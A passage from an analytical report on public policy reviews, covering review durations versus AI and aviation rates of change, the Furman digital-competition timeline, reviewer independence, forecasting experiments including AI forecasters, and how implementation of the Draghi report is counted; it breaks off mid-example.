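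## Review length measured against the speed of technology

Even a warning detailed enough to act on loses value while a government waits for the report, considers it and passes a law, because the technology keeps changing. The warning loses more value when these stages take longer or the technology changes faster.

### How long reviews take

Of the 66 British reviews that Paxton and Rutter collected, 38 (58%) took less than a year from commission to final report. The shortest took two months, and the longest two took more than four years. Lighthill spent two months on his review of artificial intelligence.

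Both four-year cases differed from an ordinary policy review. Donna Ockenden investigated failures in maternity care at one group of hospitals, which is close to the work of a public inquiry. The other case was a series of five reports, published between 2010 and 2014 under two successive leaders, on the test that decides who can claim sickness benefits. Paxton and Rutter count the series as one review.

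Paxton and Rutter's sample includes only reviews that MPs debated and that had reported by 4 July 2024, so it is not representative. A review that began in January 2023 could be included only if it finished within 18 months, while one that began in 2011 had 13 years, so the cut-off makes reviews look shorter than they are. Leaving out small, quick reviews that attracted no debate probably has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

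Public inquiries take much longer. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) gave an average of nearly five years for statutory inquiries completed in the previous five years. In April 2025 a minister told the Lords that the average was "now in excess of five years" (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). The two averages may have been calculated differently. Inquiries examine witnesses, often under oath, and usually let people respond to criticism before publication, so their length is a poor guide to how much time a policy review needs.

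The best data on how long American commissions take are their deadlines, which may differ from their actual lengths. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022) examined the laws behind 168 commissions that Congress created between 1989 and 2020. Congress gave the National Commission on the Cost of Higher Education less than six months to report and the Antitrust Modernization Commission three years or more.

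These deadlines start at different points, such as the day the law passes or the commission's first meeting. Straus estimates that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices may take six months or more, so a commission with a fixed calendar deadline can lose much of its time before it starts work. The law that created the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission in November 2003 allowed 60 days for appointments, 30 more for a first meeting and 15 months after that for the report, or about 18 months in all. The commission first met in May 2005 and reported in October 2007, nearly four years after Congress created it.

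### What extra time buys

Paxton and Rutter recommend at least six months for most reviews, so that reviewers can gather evidence, analyse the problem and try out solutions. Dame Carol Black, who has led several reviews, told them that a year was usually necessary. If a review takes longer, the minister who wanted it may have moved on.

The Pensions Commission took almost three years and is one of the most successful British reviews. It published its evidence first, so that people could agree on the problem before arguing about the remedy. It also held events with employers and employees and talked to the opposition, whose support mattered after the change of government in 2010. But the commission's subject changed slowly. When employers began enrolling their staff automatically in October 2012, almost ten years after the commission was appointed, its main argument still held because people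 were still living longer and saving too little.

The National Food Strategy is better evidence of how often ministers change jobs than of the harm done by long reviews, though it is usually cited as a warning against them. Michael Gove, as environment secretary, commissioned it from the restaurateur Henry Dimbleby. By the time Dimbleby finished in July 2021, George Eustice held the post, and he largely rejected the recommendations. Paxton and Rutter date the commission to 2018, but the formal launch came in June 2019 and Gove left the department a month later. Even a six-month review would have reported to a different minister.

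Nobody appears to have published a study that tests whether reviews that take longer make more accurate forecasts. Straus plausibly warns that a short deadline may harm the quality of a commission's work, but cites no evidence. The audits of old forecasts compared predictions by how far ahead they looked, not by how long they took to make. Individual cases don't settle the question. Lighthill took two months to produce a review whose broad forecast held for 25 years, while the US AI commission worked for about two years and still put general AI decades away.

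A study of whether longer reviews forecast better would be hard to do. Governments tend to give more time to harder subjects, so long reviews might score worse even if the extra time helped. The study would also need a large sample. If short reviews got 35% of their forecasts right, the rate in the Bryce study, and long ones got 45%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 370 independent forecasts from each group. The Bryce study scored 435 in total, and many of those were related.

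### How much a technology changes during the delay

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. A new policy takes effect after the review (*r* months), the official response (*s* months) and any legislation (*l* months). By then the capability has grown by:

growth = 2^((*r* + *s* + *l*)/*d*)

Suppose a review takes 12 months, the response takes six, and the government can act without a new law, so *l* is zero. If the capability doubles every six months, it doubles three times in those 18 months and becomes eight times as large.

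For AI, the best-known measurement comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer to find where it falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

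In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, and every 196.5 days over the whole period from 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks, because the older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, too low a limit for the strongest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

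By contrast, the fuel burned by new airliners had fallen by about 1.3% a year since the late 1960s, according to a 2015 study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. At that rate, the distance a new airliner can carry a passenger on a litre of fuel doubles about every 53 years. The table applies the formula to each case.

| Measure and doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
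|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (6 months) | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×64 |
| AI time horizon, rate since 2023 (130.8 days) | ×2.6 | ×6.9 | ×18 | ×330 |
| AI time horizon, rate since 2019 (196.5 days) | ×1.9 | ×3.6 | ×6.9 | ×48 |
| Fuel efficiency of new airliners (53 years) | ×1.01 | ×1.01 | ×1.02 | ×1.04 |

A review of airports could run for three years, as the Airports Commission nearly did, while aircraft engines became only 4% more efficient. If a minister wanted AI's time horizon to double no more than once before a policy took effect, the whole process would have to fit into 4.3 months, less than the six months Paxton and Rutter recommend for the review alone.

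The formula counts from the reviewer's appointment, so it measures how far the technology has moved since the government asked its question. It overstates how out of date the report is, because a reviewer can keep adding evidence until shortly before publication. The age of the report's evidence depends on when the reviewers stopped collecting it and on *s* and *l*.

### What the formula leaves out

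Small errors in the doubling time have a large effect because it is in the exponent. METR's previous estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, which gives 10-fold growth over 18 months instead of 18-fold. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this does not affect the formula, which uses only the doubling time. A 10% error in the doubling time would still put the 18-month factor anywhere from 14 to 25.

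The rate may also change during the review. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case for this finding. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret that evidence. If the doubling time of the time horizon halved nine months into an 18-month review, the horizon would double about 6.3 times and grow by a factor of 78.

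The most important limit is that doubling a measure, such as the AI time horizon, does not double its effects. Equal multiples of the time horizon are not even equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing the horizon tenfold from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again to five hours.

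METR's tasks also have clear instructions and mostly have results that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. Newsroom America reports that in its November tests METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A policy on work that depends on judgement might therefore become outdated slowly even as the time horizon grew several times over. But a law may become obsolete after one doubling of the time horizon if machines can then do something its drafters assumed they could not.

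### From the Furman review to a working law

The Furman review of digital competition shows how long each stage can take. In August 2018 the chancellor, Philip Hammond, appointed Jason Furman, an economist who had advised President Obama, to lead it. The panel's report, *Unlocking Digital Competition*, proposed a new unit to enforce a code of conduct for the most powerful online platforms.

| Date | Step | Months since appointment |
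|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Furman's panel publishes its report | 7 |
| March 2020 | The government accepts its six main recommendations | 19 |
| April 2021 | A Digital Markets Unit opens inside the competition regulator, without new legal powers | 32 |
| July 2021 | The government begins a consultation on those powers | 36 |
| April 2023 | Ministers introduce a bill | 57 |
| May 2024 | The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act becomes law | 70 |
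| January 2025 | The powers over digital markets take effect | 77 |
| October 2025 | The regulator first applies them to a company, Google | 86 |

In the formula, *r* was 7 months, *s* was 12 and *l* was 58. If the panel had reported on the day of its appointment, the powers would have taken effect only 9% sooner.

Legislation could have moved faster. The European Commission asked three academics for a very similar report, published in April 2019. The Commission proposed a Digital Markets Act 20 months later, and the largest platforms had to comply from March 2024. The British regulator named the first company to be covered by the British law 19 months after that. The European report was only one influence on the act, though. The British law also takes longer to apply because it leaves the regulator to write rules for each company, while the European law sets out a fixed list of duties.

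At METR's long-run rate, AI's time horizon would have doubled about 12 times in 77 months, growing nearly 4,000-fold. Yet Furman's advice did not go out of date. His subject was the market power of a few companies, and Google still handled more than 90% of British searches in 2025. The law's design also let the regulator include the AI-written answers that Google had begun to put above its search results when it applied the new powers to Google's search service. Nobody on the panel could have described those answers in 2019. The regulator left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, but said it would keep that decision under review.

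### Publishing sooner and more often

An interim report lets a government act on part of the advice early. If the twelve-month review in the first example had published its most urgent findings after four months, and the government had still taken six months to respond, the capability would have grown by a factor of 3.2 instead of 8 by the time the government acted on them. The chair of Britain's inquiry into contaminated blood products, Sir Brian Langstaff, recommended interim compensation in July 2022, and the government began paying it that October, 19 months before the final report. The US AI commission also got some proposals into law before it finished.

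Paxton and Rutter suggest interim reports for contentious subjects because these reports show how people will react to an idea. Ed Balls, a former minister, warned them that reviewers should not close off options in early statements. An interim report can easily do that, so it works best for advice that does not depend on the rest of the review. In February 2025 the British government agreed that ministers should consider requiring interim reports from long inquiries, and that an indicative deadline may sometimes be appropriate. The government added that nobody can judge an inquiry's length accurately before seeing the evidence.

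Standing bodies save the months that a temporary commission spends finding members and staff, but they can still be wrong. The National Petroleum Council, for example, failed to foresee the shale boom.

The International AI Safety Report combines a fixed timetable with a standing chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts wrote it, publishing an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. They finished writing the full edition on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a note that the results might change some of the report's conclusions. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the time horizon grows by about a third in the eight weeks between finishing the text and publishing it.

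Bengio's team decided that a yearly report was too slow and began to issue shorter updates between editions. One on capabilities came out in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November, before the second full edition in February 2026. The updates cut the longest wait for new findings from twelve months to eight and a half, so the time horizon grows about fourfold during the wait instead of sevenfold. Evenly spaced updates would have kept that growth to about twofold. The report avoids slow negotiations by making no policy recommendations, but governments still have to turn its findings into policy.

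### Speeding up the response

The Furman timetable suggests that governments can save more time by acting faster after a report than reviewers can save by finishing it sooner. In September 2026 British ministers told departments to consult the public only where there is a clear reason. The government blamed duplicate consultations for a seven-year delay in adding folic acid to flour, and said it had found around 7,000 legal duties to consult (Cabinet Office, *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, 2026).

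Press releases announcing reforms naturally feature the worst examples. In the Furman case, the consultation and the government's reply took about ten months, from July 2021 to May 2022. Ministers then took almost a year to introduce the bill, and Parliament took another 13 months to pass it. Without the consultation, the powers would have taken effect after 67 months instead of 77.

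## Independence and membership: appointment records and forecasting experiments

British ministers have often chosen reviewers with a phone call. The choice affects a review's forecasts, because reviewers bring their own views about which technologies will matter. Ministers usually describe the people they pick as independent, without saying what they are independent of.

### What a reviewer can be independent of

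Reviewers are independent of the minister who appoints them if they can reach unwelcome conclusions and publish them without permission. John Hills, a professor of social policy who advised both Labour and coalition governments, told Marrs (2013) that he let ministers see his reports only when they were "out of the printers". But Sue Lewis, the civil servant who led the team for Don Cruickshank's review of competition in British banking, which reported in 2000, recalled that her colleagues had a different idea of independence from his and wanted to control the review.

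Reviewers are independent of the industry under study if they have nothing to gain from their advice. Governments can check this by asking reviewers to declare their interests, but they do not always ask. In 2004 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some agencies were appointing advisers as "representatives" of a field of expertise. This let the advisers avoid the conflict-of-interest checks that apply to experts hired as temporary government employees.

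Reviewers are independent of a field's prevailing opinion if they do not start from its specialists' assumptions. A declaration of interests cannot show whether they do. The British officials who planned for influenza and little else shared their colleagues' beliefs and had nothing to gain from the mistake. The same was true of the energy planners who agreed that gas was too valuable to burn in power stations.

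A reviewer can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another. Lighthill had no stake in artificial intelligence and no attachment to its theories, but the council that appointed him gave him guidance on the direction to take. American law on advisory committees mainly aims to prevent the appointing authority and special interests from improperly influencing the advice. It also requires a fair balance of viewpoints, which offers some protection against received opinion. The National Academies point out that the law applies these rules to committees set up by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", and does not define that extent.

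### Whom British ministers chose

The fullest record of appointments covers "tsars", the British press's name for outsiders whom ministers publicly appoint to review or promote a policy. Levitt and Solesbury (2013) complained in *Open policy making* that no department kept a list, so the two King's College London researchers compiled their own. Paxton and Rutter give the count as 267 between 1997 and 2012, and by October 2013 it was about 300.

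In Prospect's *Who are the tsars*, Levitt and Solesbury describe how tsars were usually appointed. There was typically no advertisement, shortlist or formal interview, and only occasionally a letter of appointment. Everyone appointed was either already known to the minister or department or came recommended. The result was a narrow group, 85% men and 98% white. Some had no clear terms of reference, and about a fifth published no report. In an interim count, Levitt and Solesbury (2013) found that only 46% had professional expertise in the subject they advised on. Ministers said they valued the others' fresh minds.

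The numbers need careful interpretation because "tsar" covers very different jobs. The Institute for Government, in *"Tsars" in their eyes*, objected that the study put a drugs tsar with executive powers in the same category as the formal commission on pensions. Some appointees were ambassadors for a cause, and nobody expected them to forecast anything.

Paxton and Rutter counted only reviews, and classified each lead reviewer by the profession they had worked in longest. Of the 64 they could classify, 15 came from politics, 11 from law, three from academia and one from engineering. The table compares the two studies.

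| Background | Tsars, 1997–2012 (interim count) | Lead reviewers, 2010–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 40% | 14% |
| Public services | 28% | Not a single category |
| Academia and research | 23% | 5% |
| Politics | 18% | 23% |
| Civil service | 9% | 6% |
| Law | 8% | 17% |
| Media | 5% | 5% |
| Engineering | Not listed | 2% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because Levitt and Solesbury could count a person under several backgrounds, so the apparent fall in the share of business people and academics may partly reflect the counting method. Both studies suggest that people trained in science or engineering rarely lead British reviews. This may not be a serious weakness, since Wise's audit of old American predictions found that expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy. Few of the 66 reviews were about technology, and a lawyer leading a technical review can hire engineers.

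The bigger worry for foresight is that ministers appoint people they know. People in the same circles have often read the same reports and absorbed the same assumptions, so appointing several of them adds less independent judgment than you would expect from their number.

#### The rules since then

In 2013 Levitt and Solesbury drafted a four-page code requiring departments to set out a reviewer's remit and degree of independence in writing. Otto Thoresen, who had reviewed financial advice for the government, thought he would have benefited from clearer terms, but Peter Waller, a former civil servant, expected officials to use the code to slow reviewers down and stop new thinking. The Cabinet Office said it wanted to keep some flexibility.

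Several reports on standards in government later criticised the secrecy of these appointments, and in July 2023 ministers promised to publish guidance and an annual list, according to the Institute for Government's *Public appointments in 2023* (2023). Until then, departments had relied on an internal note. The revised version, the UK government's *Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2024), was also written for officials, and published guidance replaced it in October 2025.

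The UK government's current *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) requires every appointee to declare their interests and normally requires departments to publish the terms of reference. A role should usually last less than 18 months. For a controversial appointment, a senior official must also interview the candidate about conflicts of interest. Ministers still do not have to hold an open competition, and in most cases are not expected to.

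Under the guidance, appointees are also expected to work unpaid unless the department's top official agrees otherwise. This favours people who are retired, wealthy or on someone else's payroll. It can also limit the work. Sir Howard Davies told Paxton and Rutter that he tried to minimise demands on the members of the Airports Commission because the department refused to pay them.

### Insiders and outsiders

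The earlier case studies do not show that insiders forecast better than outsiders, or the reverse. The American committee that backed an open network in 1994 consisted largely of insiders and chose well. Théry, also an insider, chose badly, as did the oil and gas executives who planned for imports just before the shale boom. The US AI commission misjudged language models even though several members worked for companies developing AI. Among the outsiders, Lighthill was broadly right for 25 years, while William Paley, a broadcaster whom Truman asked about raw materials, produced an accurate total from inaccurate component forecasts.

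Six cases are too few to settle the question. Even if both outsiders had succeeded and all four insiders had failed, that split would occur by chance one time in 15. The six cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample of reviews in general.

The labels "insider" and "outsider" are uncertain too. Théry was an insider in telecommunications but an outsider to the internet, so his mistake could count against either group. Insiders and outsiders also tend to receive different tasks. A minister who wants a national industrial strategy calls in someone from the industry, while a research council that doubts a field calls in someone from outside it. Experiments can avoid these problems by giving the same questions to different kinds of people and groups.

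### Meetings, averages and the Delphi method

A commission normally meets, argues and agrees on a text. The simplest alternative is to ask each member privately for an estimate and average the answers. The Delphi method, which RAND used for its 1964 forecasts, adds rounds of anonymous feedback, sometimes including the reasons for extreme answers.

In theory, anonymity stops a forceful or senior member from dominating. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists this among the method's benefits, and the extra cost and the people who drop out between rounds among its drawbacks. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, counted the results of earlier studies:

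| Comparison | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi against averaged individual estimates | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Delphi against ordinary discussion groups | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary discussion is much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original, in which the members are experts.

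Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) called traditional meetings inefficient and ineffective for forecasting. Two of them then ran an experiment that only partly supported that view. For *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) recruited 227 people and formed 11 groups for each of the four methods. People in nominal groups wrote down their own estimates before and after a structured discussion, and those in prediction markets traded at prices that represented forecasts. Each group answered ten factual questions with a percentage.

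The four methods did not differ significantly overall. Delphi matched the meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also could not test the main strength of meetings, because the questions did not depend on members holding different information. A real commission might include a doctor, an economist and an engineer because each knows things the others do not.

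#### When talking helps

Discussion has made groups more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) offers an explanation based on a new experiment and a reanalysis of four earlier ones. People exchanged only numbers in three of the earlier experiments, much as in a computerised Delphi, and chatted freely in the fourth.

Suppose five members estimate the percentage of cars that will be electric in a future year as 10, 12, 14, 24 and 40. The average is 20. If the true figure is 13, three of the five are on the correct side of the average, so a member who dominates the discussion, and is no more likely to be right than the others, has a 60% chance of moving the group in the right direction. If the true figure is 30, only two are on the correct side and the chance falls to 40%. Discussion therefore tends to make the group's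 estimate more accurate when most members start on the correct side of the average, and less accurate otherwise.

The earlier experiments had mostly used easier questions. In the reanalysis, the majority leaned towards the truth in 63% of cases, compared with 49.5% in the new experiment. This matters for technological disruption because most members will probably not expect a change that overturns current assumptions.

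The best evidence that discussion improves estimates comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues. They asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had groups of five discuss some of the questions and agree on answers. Averaging the answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging all 5,180 individual estimates. A second experiment, with 100 people in a laboratory, had the same result.

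Each group could correct its members' silly mistakes, and because the groups never heard each other, their remaining errors partly cancelled out. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports that other researchers have replicated the result in several settings but still understand little about when a group's consensus helps. A government could imitate the design by giving the same question to several small panels. But discussion would be less useful in forecasting for 2040 than in estimating the Eiffel Tower's height, which someone in the group may remember.

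*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* comes closer to the choice a minister faces. It tested a procedure in which experts investigate a question, discuss it, and give private estimates before and after the discussion, which an organiser then averages. The questions were about natural resources, and the participants were in eight randomly chosen groups of five to nine people. Before any discussion, the typical group average had an error score of 0.032, against 0.042 for the typical individual. Participants' backgrounds and expertise did not clearly predict who would do well. The groups' scores also varied much less than individuals' scores, so a randomly chosen group was less risky than one person picked in advance.

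### Generalists against specialists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts in the 1980s because eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about the future (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules that continued recent trends. Experts who were more in demand with the media tended to be less accurate, so governments that choose reviewers by reputation may get worse forecasts.

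Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. About an hour of training in handling probabilities improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The project called its best 2% "superforecasters", most of whom were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Most questions concerned events less than a year away.

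In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists the same questions, including some about technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

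The totals conceal opposite mistakes in different fields.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the progress AI made on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Of which, an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 (actual: $7.50 per kg) | $4.50 | $3.50 |
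| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 (actual: 0.01 million tonnes) | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and this works well on most questions because most possible dramatic changes never happen. A commission of superforecasters would probably raise fewer false alarms about disruption than a commission of specialists, but it would also miss more of the disruption that occurs.

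Individual participants in the tournament forecast no more accurately than two simple rules, always predicting no change and always extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The people who were more accurate on these short-term questions did not share a consistent view about dangers later in the century, so commissioners cannot yet use a tournament to identify the right reviewer for a fifty-year question.

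Forecasting panels can now include AI programs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the institute's July 2026 finding that AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) records a similar result from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI programs by an average of only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points. Adding weak forecasters to a strong panel can undo much of the benefit of its size.

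### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Specialists have their best chance to outdo generalists when technology is moving fast. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel, checked forecasts of AI made since early 2025, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table gives some of these forecasts.

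| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
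| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. He estimates that things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics. Four years earlier, the commission he chaired had called general AI "decades away".

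Todd's explanations of his own errors would help any reviewer. He was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the early scores. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled can mean that a high one is near.

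The comparison probably exaggerates how far everyone fell short. By April, a forecast for December 2026 may already have proved too low, but it can't prove too high until December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may still turn out to be too high. The questions are also closely related, so one surprise about the speed of AI affects several rows. And company leaders, who profit from optimism, would have looked much worse over most earlier decades of AI, such as when McCarthy lost his bet on chess.

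Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. By contrast, Wise had found that people making older predictions were worse at foreseeing a technology's effects than the technology itself. In this case the correct forecast was little change, which is usually easier to predict.

### The arithmetic of shared views

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out, but shared errors do not. Suppose a commission has *n* members, each of whose estimates has an error with variance σ², so that σ is the typical size of one member's error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if one member's mistake gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average is:

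variance = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The formula comes from adding *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *n*². Its square root is the typical error of the average. With 15 members and a correlation of 0.6, that is √((1 + 14 × 0.6) / 15), or about 79% of one member's typical error. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 40%.

| Correlation between members' errors | 1 member | 3 members | 5 members | 15 members | Very many members |
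|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 58% | 45% | 26% | Near 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 63% | 53% | 40% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 86% | 82% | 79% | 77% |

Three people with different views therefore do better than 15 who think alike, and if the correlation between members' errors is 0.6, even an enormous commission is hardly more accurate than one with five members. Nobody has measured this correlation for real commissions, but the natural-resources experiment gives a rough idea. Its groups cut the typical error by about 24%, and if they averaged seven members, the formula gives a correlation of around 0.5. The participants had made their estimates separately, so the correlation could easily be higher in a commission whose members all know the same minister.

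The formula also helps a government that has appointed one expert choose between an insider and an outsider as the second member. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's reduces the typical error of their average forecast to 89% of the first expert's alone. Adding an outsider whose typical error is 20% larger, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the expert's, reduces it to 82%. An outsider with a typical error nearly 40% larger would still help as much as the second expert, but one who knows nothing would make the forecast worse.

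The formula assumes that members' errors average out to zero over many questions and that someone averages their estimates. A commission that instead agrees on one number through debate may end up with its chair's view, whatever the members first thought.

### When a commission should beat a single author

A commission should forecast better than a single reviewer when its members know different things and write down their estimates before they meet. The question must also have an answer that can be averaged, such as a cost, a date or a probability. The best member may still be more accurate than the group, but the minister would have to identify that person in advance, and the IDEA experiment suggests that credentials are a poor guide.

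These advantages depend on the number of independent estimates in the report rather than the number of people who sign it. A single reviewer can get most of the benefit by sending 15 people an anonymous questionnaire, as long as they are not all the reviewer's friends. A commission of 15 may get almost none of it if it begins by discussing a paper from its own staff. When the whole field agrees on a question, more specialists add little, and the money would be better spent on a few people who doubt the consensus.

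But governments do not choose reviewers only for accuracy. Paxton and Rutter found that ministers want outsiders who can lend credibility to proposals that would meet resistance if they came from the government. The Labour government's choice of David Gauke, a former Conservative justice secretary, to review prison sentences makes sense on those grounds, whatever his skill at forecasting. Credibility matters because an accurate forecast does the public little good if nobody acts on it. A single author can also write a clearer report than a panel, which risks drafting by committee.

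The objection is a good reason not to hand reviews over to superforecasters, but persuading and forecasting can be separate jobs. A respected public figure can lead the review and write the recommendations, while a panel of little-known forecasters estimates the costs and dates those recommendations depend on. The drawback for the minister is that the estimates may contradict the policy the review was supposed to support.

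Consensus reports can also hide disagreement that would be useful to the reader. If 12 members of a commission put the chance of some disruption at 10% and the other three put it at 60%, the average is 20%, and the report will probably call the change unlikely. The minister will not learn that a fifth of the members think it more likely than not.

Longer discussion might not bring the two camps to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and paid them for doing so, but few changed their minds. A commission could instead print each member's estimate without a name. The minister in the example would then see that three members thought the change more likely than not, and could ask why.

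## Counts of how many recommendations were carried out

A growing number of organisations track what governments do with the recommendations of strategic reviews. They usually measure the implementation rate, which is the share of a review's recommendations they judge the government to have carried out by a given date. The rate depends heavily on the counting method. In 2026, careful counts for the same European report ranged from 15.7% to 41.3%.

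### How an implementation rate is built

In September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president and Italian prime minister, to review Europe's competitiveness. His report came out on 9 September 2024, with about 400 pages of recommendations on 20 policy areas, including energy, defence, computing and finance.

The European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank, listed 383 recommendations from the report and sorted them a year later by how far the EU had got. Eunews (2025) reported that 11.2% were complete (43 recommendations), 20.1% partly implemented (77), 46% in progress (176) and 22.7% not implemented (87). The counts are calculated from the percentages. WKO's *Handlungsdruck wächst* (2025), a chart from the Austrian chamber of commerce, also shows 43 complete.

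Any implementation rate can be written as:

rate = Σ(*w* × *s*) / Σ*w*

Here *w* is the weight of a recommendation and *s* is the credit it earns, from 0 for no action to 1 for full implementation. EPIC weights every recommendation equally, and its headline figure credits only complete ones, so the rate is 43 / 383, or 11.2%. With the same data, giving half credit to partly implemented recommendations raises the rate to (43 + 38.5) / 383, or about 21%, and also giving a third to those in progress raises it to about 37%.

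*Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, uses a more elaborate version of this count and puts implementation at 30% as of 1 May 2026. Its researchers, helped by an AI tool, extracted 567 recommendations, but 177 of them are general and mostly serve as headings for the other 390. The 30% figure is based on the 390 detailed recommendations, while a simple average across the 177 general ones gives 37%.

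Institut Montaigne weights each recommendation by how hard the necessary legal step is. A Commission guideline, which needs nobody else's approval, has a weight of 1, an ordinary EU regulation 3, and a treaty change, which every member state must ratify, 5. A measure that the EU has adopted only in part gets at most half credit, and one that the Commission has formally proposed gets at most a third. The credit falls further if the EU chose a weaker legal instrument than Draghi recommended.

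Suppose a heading covers three recommendations:

- Draghi asked for new guidelines, and the Commission published them. The weight is 1 and the credit is 1.
- He asked for a regulation, and the Commission has proposed one. The weight is 3 and the credit is 1/3.
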